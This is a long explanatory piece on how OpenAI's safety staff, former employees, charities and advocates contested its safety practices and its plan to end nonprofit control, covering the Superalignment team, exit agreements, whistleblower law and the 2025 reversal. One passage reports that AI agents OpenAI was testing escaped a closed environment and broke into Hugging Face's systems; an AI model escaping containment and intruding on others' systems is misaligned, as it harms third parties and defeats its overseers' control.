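OpenAI does not seem to have changed its policies when Anthropic's founders left. Their departure mattered more later, because safety researchers who lost patience with OpenAI could now do the same work elsewhere for similar pay, which made resigning much easier. Anthropic also competed with OpenAI for staff, customers and capital, but it added another company to the race to build AGI that OpenAI had warned about in its Charter.

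### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control an AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The team needed computing power for experiments on large models, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

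The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded anything the company bought later. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the amount over the four years. If the team received 5% of the 2023 total each year and OpenAI's total quadrupled, the team would then be using little more than 1% of the company's computing power.

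The team apparently got much less computing power than OpenAI had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. The team had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it might have meant 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth.

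Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. But Leike wrote under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions or offer its own figures. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, which greatly weakened a defense it could have made, that more than three of the four years remained.

Within a few days, OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, Leike resigned, and the company broke up their team, telling the remaining members, about 25 people, that it would move them to other teams. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep improving. They also said they would concentrate on testing models already in development rather than on theories about controlling far more capable ones.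 In effect, they defended giving up the kind of research Leike had resigned over.

The failed attempt to remove Altman may have made the team's position worse. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after that, while another said the team had struggled from the beginning. Both accounts could be right, since the team was already short of computing power when it lost its most powerful advocate.

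Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, and that the company had allowed nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a major new model, before its launch. At the end of the year, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it was also dissolving her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell could have moved to another job at the company but saw none that would let her continue this work, so she left.

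Campbell described these events to the jury in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said "it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work". Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Her position directly challenges OpenAI's main argument for raising so much money, and is easier to defend if the mission is to make AI safe than if it is to build AGI first.

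The resignations drew attention to the broken pledge, but they did not get the team its computing power or save either team.

### Equity in exchange for silence

For years, people who left OpenAI could not easily explain why, because the company asked them to sign a separation agreement that barred them from criticizing it for life. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticized the company, stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

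At a company whose value was rising quickly, that stake could be most of what a person owned. The agreements also meant that, before May 2024, the public could not take a former employee's silence as a sign that the person had left on good terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, did not sign. Vox revealed the terms the next month, the week Leike resigned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Within days, Vox obtained documents containing similar terms, signed by Altman and other executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took these as a sign that Altman did know. The signatures alone don't prove that, since executives sign many documents they haven't read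 closely, but they do show that the company's top leaders approved the practice.

OpenAI then quickly backed down. It told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, and it removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

This is the clearest success OpenAI's former staff have had. The company had kept the terms for years but dropped them within days of their becoming public. Altman said it had already begun to revise its paperwork, but nothing suggests that it would have released former employees so soon without the publicity. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI did not have to delay a product or disappoint an investor, and keeping the terms would have frightened people it wanted to hire. Still, the change made later criticism much less risky.

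### The right to warn

Some former employees used that freedom almost immediately. In June 2024, thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the leading AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, as VentureBeat reported, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- to drop any agreement that bans criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against critics by touching their equity
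- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns about risks in public, so long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept. Employers can usually tolerate a complaint to a regulator, but few will agree in advance to let an employee decide when to publish company secrets. The signatories answered that the first three commitments would make such leaks rare by giving employees other ways to raise concerns. They also had a good reason to want special protection, because ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers people who report illegal acts, and most of what worried them was legal.

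Senator Warren and Representative Trahan raised both the open letter and the exit agreements in a letter to Altman. William Saunders, who had signed the open letter, told a Senate committee that he resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". Saunders (2024) asked for an independent oversight body and for rules requiring companies to share the results of safety tests, but neither the letters nor the testimony obliged any company to act.

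Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, developers of frontier models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or punish them for doing so. The law calls a risk catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report such a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update the person who made the report.

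The law gives the signatories roughly half of what they wanted. It protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on a product team who happens to notice a problem may not qualify. It also doesn't protect people who go to the press, as those who exposed the exit agreements did.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had included whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, SB 1047, before the exit agreements became public, so the law's whistleblower rules did not originate with the letter. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. OpenAI's former staff probably helped SB 53 by giving legislators a vivid example of a company buying silence, but it is hard to say how much.

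### Former employees go to court

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees submitted an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit, which at that stage aimed to stop OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control of its business. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. Most of the twelve, including Campbell, Kokotajlo and Saunders, had worked on safety or policy.

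The former employees told the court that OpenAI managers had regularly assured staff that nonprofit control was critical to the mission, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). They also described a company-wide meeting in late 2020, around the time Anthropic's founders were leaving, where Altman reportedly said the nonprofit's oversight would keep safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit.

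If this account is right, OpenAI's structure was part of what it offered recruits, alongside salary and equity. Some people presumably took the job, or turned down another, because of it. But an employee who joined because of that promise has no standing to enforce it. The twelve could only support the case brought by Musk, who owned a competing AI company.

They argued that giving up control "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted by NBC San Diego. They also warned that a company free of the nonprofit would have reason to cut corners on safety and no reason to honor the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment.

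One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a personal declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". Markov had moved to Anthropic, so OpenAI could easily reply that he was a competitor's employee looking after his own interests. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes it hard to dismiss him on those grounds.

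OpenAI responded, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It added that its business would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. This did not address the former employees' main objection, that the nonprofit would lose control. The nonprofit could easily survive, and even become very rich, without controlling anything. Anthropic was also a poor comparison, because no charity had ever controlled it.

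The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that point. Outside court, several of the twelve also signed *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter to the attorneys general. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, but so many others were pressing it by then that it is impossible to isolate the brief's contribution. Campbell did give evidence when the case reached trial a year later.

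### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026 worries about safety had spread far beyond the people who had resigned. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August.

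The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", including ways to verify that every company was slowing down. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause.

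OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and some company leaders signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

With that much support from management, the statement amounted to staff and executives lobbying the government together, and it put little pressure on the companies. In it, they blamed competition for the speed of development and did not ask any company to act first, which also suited the executives. Earlier that year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had pressed their own employers in a signed letter not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign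 open letter* reported.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that the statement was still "softpedaling" a risk that could end civilization. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, since blunter wording would have lost many of the most important signatures. The signatories' comments support this, as they could agree on preparing a way to slow AI development but probably not on when to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive, while a colleague who also signed was against stopping.

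The break-in at Hugging Face may have done more than the signatures to change Altman's position. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. No resignation or open letter had led to such a pause. The employees' statement did make it easier for others to take up the idea. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to coordinate the pace of development themselves.

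Staff warnings can also help officials who have the power to act. After the break-in, California sued OpenAI for endangering the public. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It is harder for a company to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen a danger if its own staff had described it.

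### How much leverage do safety-minded staff have?

The idea that researchers and former staff have a great deal of leverage is based largely on the events of November 2023. The later episodes differed in almost every way that mattered then.

| Episode at OpenAI | Staff involved | What they threatened | What it meant for their equity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter backing Altman, 2023 | Nearly all of about 770 | To move to Microsoft together | Protected a planned share sale | Altman returned within days |
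| Superalignment resignations, 2024 | Two leaders of a team of more than 25 | Nothing | Put it at risk if they spoke out | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | About 350 of 10,500 | Nothing | Little immediate effect | OpenAI endorsed the statement |

The first difference is size. The 25 or so people left on the Superalignment team amounted to about 3% of OpenAI's workforce at the time of the 2023 revolt. OpenAI could lose all of them and still release products, and it presented GPT-4o in the same week that the team's leaders left. The 2026 signatories were also about 3% of staff, based on LinkedIn employee numbers that Mowshowitz quotes. They included people OpenAI would struggle to replace, such as its chief scientist and several researchers who train its models. If that group threatened to leave over a particular release, the company would have to take the threat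 seriously. But they had signed a statement explaining why no company could be expected to slow down alone, which is almost the opposite of such a threat.

The 2023 letter also protected its signatories' shares, whereas an employee who wants to delay a profitable model is asking colleagues to accept a financial loss, which can be large, as Markov's case shows.

Safety-minded staff might still have a slower influence through recruiting. If OpenAI attracted people with its mission, a reputation for neglecting that mission should make hiring harder or more expensive. The company may have had to pay more, or hire people who cared less about the mission, but there is little sign that it has run short of applicants. Its workforce has grown more than tenfold since the revolt, and it kept growing after its best-known safety researchers left.

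Some people think resigning makes matters worse because it leaves a lab with fewer internal critics. The Superalignment team's experience partly supports this view. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and nobody could replace him. Leike seems to have understood the problem, because in his farewell message, quoted by Goldman (2024), he told the colleagues who stayed that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

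Staying only helps if managers listen, though, and Leike's team had been asking for computing power for months. OpenAI still had worried employees, and its head of safety was among those who signed in 2026. But it had lost senior people who were willing to argue publicly with the company, and they were harder to replace.

Many of them went to Anthropic. The list of signatories copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows Leike, Markov and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, working there. Nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, about three times OpenAI's share. Part of that gap may be because Anthropic's chief executive signed and OpenAI's did not, but it also fits with safety-minded researchers gathering at one company. That is good for safety if Anthropic can act on their advice when doing so is expensive, but bad if the most important decisions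 are made at the labs they left.

Leaving at least allowed people to speak. The public learned about the missing computing power and the exit agreements from people who had resigned, or who talked to reporters anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity. Even with their companies' endorsement, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 kept their names off the list.

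## How did outside groups fight OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its charity's control of the business, which gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a specific decision to make. Unlike the former employees who could tell the public what had happened inside OpenAI, the two officials could make the company change course. For the next ten months, charities, AI safety advocates, academics and corporate watchdogs tried to persuade them to step in.

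### Control in exchange for shares

OpenAI (2024) published the plan on December 27. Its capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire staff and run "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI expected the nonprofit to become one of the best-resourced in history.

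None of those fields is AI safety. Grants to hospitals don't make the next model safer, and they might make people less likely to ask whether it is safe. OpenAI also did not explain who would now ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which was still the nonprofit's legal purpose. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" within a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted to know how OpenAI would divide the voting rights, and feared that a separate, well-funded nonprofit would make it easier for the PBC to turn into a "normal company".

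### Critics with different aims

OpenAI's competitors were among the first to object. Musk had sued in August 2024, and in December Meta urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the conversion, in a letter seen by Reuters and described in The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital*. Both stood to gain if OpenAI struggled to raise money. OpenAI could therefore suggest that all its critics were on Musk's side, which hurt those who had no such interest.

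California's charities were mainly worried about money. In January 2025 a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works on Latino economic opportunity, wrote to Bonta. The coalition demanded that the conversion not go ahead unless OpenAI's charitable assets were properly valued and reserved for public benefit, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*. On April 9 the coalition, with about 60 members by then, filed a formal petition that obliged Bonta's office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

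The coalition had in mind a precedent from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become ordinary companies only after their charitable assets had gone permanently to the public good, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* recounts. One of those conversions created The California Endowment, a large health foundation that signed the petition. For a foundation with that history, a conversion at the right price can be very good. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said in its *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to* (2025), "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit."

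There was reason to think that OpenAI's nonprofit would get too little. In January 2025, press reports put its planned stake at about $30 billion. The next month, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* observed that the offer was probably meant to push up the price or disrupt the deal, and OpenAI called it a sham. But it gave the officials who had to judge whether the terms were fair a much higher figure to consider.

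AI safety advocates wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company, whatever price it was offered, because they expected AGI to be dangerous and wanted its developer to have a legal duty to the public. Three people did most of the work on *Not for Private Gain*, the advocates' letter to the attorneys general. Page Hedley, a lawyer, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Sunny Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, an AI policy nonprofit. Tyler Whitmer had left a career in commercial litigation to found Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

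Corporate watchdogs such as The Midas Project documented how OpenAI and its leaders had behaved. Their evidence mattered to both of the other groups because officials had less reason to accept new promises from OpenAI's leaders if those leaders had a record of breaking them.

Some of the groups had ties to one another, though their aims differed. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, signed the charities' petition and also funded Encode. Obsolete's reporter disclosed that he held a residency at Omidyar Network. Hedley had recently left a job at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI risk and other causes. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported that the organizers of *Not for Private Gain* told Obsolete they had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors, including Musk, and that none of their signatories worked for a competitor.

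OpenAI looked for civic allies of its own. In April it set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future charitable work. *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025) described the commission as arriving just when the company needed to shore up support for its plan. The commission's best-known member was Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union. Two of its five members had held senior posts at The California Endowment, one as chief executive, so OpenAI was recruiting from the same circles that had petitioned against it.

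### The argument of "Not For Private Gain"

The advocates sent their letter to both attorneys general on April 17, 2025 and published it on April 23. More than 30 people signed, including three Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees. The signature list in *Not for Private Gain* shows OpenAI employment dates for ten people because it also includes Hedley.

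The signatories began by arguing that the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to do this. OpenAI's leaders had once agreed. Greg Brockman said in 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI," and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed.

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was that it had to keep up with competitors. But if the purpose is for AGI to go well, OpenAI has to show that the world is better off when OpenAI wins, and the signatories thought the best evidence for that was the legal duty it now wanted to drop. They also addressed worries about China, arguing that a charity that wanted an American lab to build AGI first could give its computing power and staff to another American lab.

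They then argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control. Because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose, a large sum for health care would not make up for losing influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a hypothetical nuclear safety nonprofit selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

A 2002 case gave the signatories some support. A charitable trust tried to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale. A court doubted that even a premium for control would be enough, because so few trusts own anything like it. The signatories added that OpenAI did not seem to be offering a premium. The nonprofit would swap its existing right to future profits for shares, and the published plan included no valuation of the control it would lose.

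The letter also listed six safeguards in the existing structure, most of which Altman had described to Congress in May 2023 as reasons to trust OpenAI. The table shows whether the organizers thought each would remain under the December plan and under the revised plan OpenAI announced in May 2025.

| Existing safeguard | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
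| Leaders have a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit gets the rest | Reportedly no | No |
| A majority of directors are independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps its stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Unknown |

The signatories wrote that "most, if not all" of the safeguards would go. That was a fair reading of a vague plan, though the fate of two of the six safeguards was unknown and the claim about one rested on press reports. OpenAI had built the structure deliberately. When asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not simply become a PBC, Brockman replied that it needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full nonprofit control. OpenAI now proposed to give up those rules to become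 a PBC.

The argument about price is the easiest to challenge. Obsolete's reporter, though broadly sympathetic, could imagine a sale that might serve the mission better than control did. An independent charity with $150 billion and a mandate to lobby for binding rules on every lab might achieve more, because other labs could overtake OpenAI if it slowed down for safety. The nonprofit had also tried to use its control in November 2023 and failed within five days, so the power it was giving up had not worked in practice.

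The signatories had partly anticipated this. They wrote that stopping the restructuring would not be enough, because the existing safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove those safeguards. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to ensure the board had its own staff, budget and information. They saw OpenAI's neglect of a duty as a reason for officials to enforce it. This is a good legal answer, but it depends on finding directors who would use the board's power differently next time.

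OpenAI responded much as it had to the twelve former employees' court brief earlier in April, again remarking that some of its critics now worked at Anthropic. The organizers pointed out that none of the former employees who had signed their letter worked there.

### OpenAI reverses its decision

On May 5, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, both explained that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the two attorneys general.

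Much of the December plan survived. The company would still become a PBC, give the nonprofit shares, and remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked like one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. His argument has some merit, since a company with strong competitors is less likely to earn the enormous profits that the caps were meant to capture. But if profits were never going to reach the caps, keeping the caps would not have reduced investors' returns.

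Taylor called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, and Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Within two days, Altman also said that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). If Taylor was right, investors who had insisted on a new structure were content with little change.

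Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI sent California a 13-page reply to the charities' petition. The company's lawyers wrote that, under nonprofit control, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

The lawyers rejected nearly everything the charities had asked for. They said the health-insurer precedent depended on a statute about nonprofits that run or control health facilities. They called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct on May 15, but when the charities filed their petition on April 9, OpenAI's announced plan was to eliminate that control. The lawyers also wrote that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its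 downfall".

Meanwhile, OpenAI was sending coalition members friendly emails that offered a partnership built on trust and shared goals. Orson Aguilar, who leads LatinoProsperity, forwarded one to Obsolete with the letter and complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Like Musk, the charities wanted a high valuation, but their positions otherwise had little in common. The charities would have let the conversion go ahead if the public received the proceeds.

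### Could the nonprofit control the company in name only?

The *Not for Private Gain* organizers welcomed the reversal but did not trust it. On May 12 they wrote to the attorneys general again, arguing in this update that a charity could appoint every director of a PBC and still be unable to make the company put its mission first.

OpenAI's old company was a limited liability company, whose owners can write most of their own rules, and its operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a PBC, by contrast, have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, no matter who appointed them. If the directors decide that this balance requires them to release a risky but profitable model, the nonprofit can dismiss them, but their replacements will have the same legal duty and the same facts, and may feel bound to make the same decision.

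The nonprofit would also lose the power it had under the old agreement to direct the company's daily work. A controlling shareholder can elect and remove directors and vote on major transactions, but it normally can't give orders about a particular model.

The attorneys general would lose power as a result. They supervise the charity but have no special authority over a PBC's board, so they could only make the charity use whatever powers it still had. If those powers were too weak to protect the mission, the attorneys general couldn't protect it either.

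These were the defaults under Delaware law. OpenAI had published few details, and the organizers acknowledged that it could write stronger terms into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. They asked for the certificate to state that directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and for the nonprofit or someone equally independent to get enough power to enforce that duty. Whitmer and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had also signed, made the case to a wider audience in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*.

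OpenAI settled one open point in its May 15 letter by confirming that the nonprofit could dismiss directors. This was probably not a concession to critics, because a spokesperson had told reporters the same thing on the day of the reversal. Whitmer called the power "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC the nonprofit has today".

Other observers were less worried. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, Mowshowitz found the arrangement "not ideal but ultimately acceptable", partly because the old structure was so strange and complicated. The critics had the stronger legal argument, because a power to dismiss directors does not create a duty to put the mission first. Five months later, the attorneys general secured that duty, but only for decisions on safety and security.

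### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which had also signed the April letter, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive of court filings, news reports, company documents and statements by former staff. It sorts them into concerns about the restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and conflicts of interest. The two groups said they had accepted no money or editorial direction from OpenAI's competitors.

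Most of the material was already public, but it had come out piece by piece over several years. The archive was useful because it let officials and reporters see material such as the exit agreements in one place, next to the assurances OpenAI was offering for the future. As a collection of complaints, the archive is one-sided by design, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI compares with other labs, which have attracted fewer investigators.

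The section on conflicts of interest bore most directly on the restructuring. OpenAI's safeguards relied on independent directors, and the company counted directors as independent if they held no OpenAI equity. But a director can profit from OpenAI's growth in other ways. Adam D'Angelo runs Poe, an app that sells access to OpenAI's models, and Taylor co-founded Sierra, a startup that builds customer-service agents with them. The later *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the same organizers as *Not for Private Gain*, raised the same problem and expressed regret that the PBC's board would decide which of its members were independent.

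### Subpoenas to the critics

OpenAI had hinted in its May letter that its critics were helping Musk. Over the following months, it looked for proof by using his lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had questioned the restructuring, including Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Whitmer's group.

The subpoenas became widely known in October 2025, when Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and a signatory of the April letter, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve him with one. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

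Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded a list of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He would have been happy to tell the company that he had no money from Musk. He also said the dispute had made insurers unwilling to cover his organization, a serious problem for a group with a tiny staff.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case by filing a brief supporting Musk. He argued that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it, and that it was entitled to ask who was funding the groups that sided with Musk and whether they were coordinating with him. He described the subpoenas, and having a deputy deliver them, as routine.

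Courts allow a party to demand relevant documents from outsiders, and OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. Encode had filed its brief, and another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, had received a large donation from Musk a decade earlier. Those facts justify asking about Musk's money and his contacts with the groups, but they don't explain why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's messages about a state bill or the names of reporters the nonprofit had spoken to. The Midas Project had not even joined Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

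The demands were broad enough to make it reasonable to suspect intimidation, but they don't prove intent, because corporate litigators often ask for far more than they expect to get. Calvin said that Encode had objected and handed over no private messages, and that OpenAI never followed up. The subpoenas were still a burden. A legal fight that a company worth $500 billion can easily fund can take up months of a small nonprofit's time, which may discourage other groups from criticizing OpenAI.

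### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

The attorneys general have the strongest claim to credit for the reversal. They could go to court and demand internal documents that campaigners would not see. They were also involved early. Bonta's office said in October 2025 that it had been investigating for a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), so its investigation began well before either coalition wrote to him. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, filed a brief in Musk's case around the time of the December announcement to say that her office was watching.

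SoftBank's deadline, with $20 billion at stake, strengthened the state officials' position. A lawsuit by either state could easily have lasted beyond the deadline, so the officials could have done serious damage by suing, even if they eventually lost.

The campaigners' influence is harder to measure. OpenAI credited "civic leaders", listing them before the attorneys general, but never said which leaders it meant. It could have meant the charities that had petitioned against the plan, or the commission it had appointed three weeks earlier. Crediting civic leaders also looked better than admitting that the two attorneys general might have sued.

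The timing also gives little reason to think the April letter changed the board's plan. The board is unlikely to have redesigned a company valued at $300 billion and discussed the result with regulators in two states in the twelve days after the letter became public.

In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025, Whitmer said "I don't think we'll ever really know" how much difference the outside pressure made. He thought it had encouraged the officials to take on a very rich opponent and had given offices with little experience of AI the background they needed. His most concrete evidence was that the organizers had written about the "primacy" of the mission, an unusual term in this kind of document, and the word appeared in one of the final agreements.

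There is better evidence that the organizers influenced the details. In May they had asked for the PBC's certificate to put the mission above shareholders' interests, and in October the attorneys general required such a clause for safety and security decisions. Lawyers in those offices could have thought of it themselves, but the organizers had already described the problem and proposed this remedy in writing. They probably did more to shape what control meant than to bring about the decision to keep it.

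The charities got part of what they wanted. When Taylor (2025) announced the completed recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone* on October 28, the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. Reports in January had implied a stake of 9% to 19%, a difference of roughly $35 billion to $85 billion at OpenAI's value that autumn. Musk's bid and the states' own financial advisers may have contributed as much to the increase as the petition did. But the charities did not get an independent foundation, since nearly the same people sit on its board and the company's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organizations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

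Musk's lawsuit probably mattered as well, though less because he might win than because of the questions it raised. In March 2025 the judge had refused to freeze the restructuring but offered an early trial. If the nonprofit sold control, OpenAI would have to defend the price in court, with Musk's $97.4 billion offer on record. Keeping the nonprofit in control removed that problem, and OpenAI's lawyers immediately told California that Musk's bid was now irrelevant because control would not change hands. The reversal did not end the lawsuit, which Musk took to trial.

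All of these pressures succeeded on a point that OpenAI could concede without serious harm to itself. OpenAI conceded nothing on the profit caps, although the signatories of the April letter had asked both attorneys general to keep them.

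## What did the attorneys general make OpenAI agree to?

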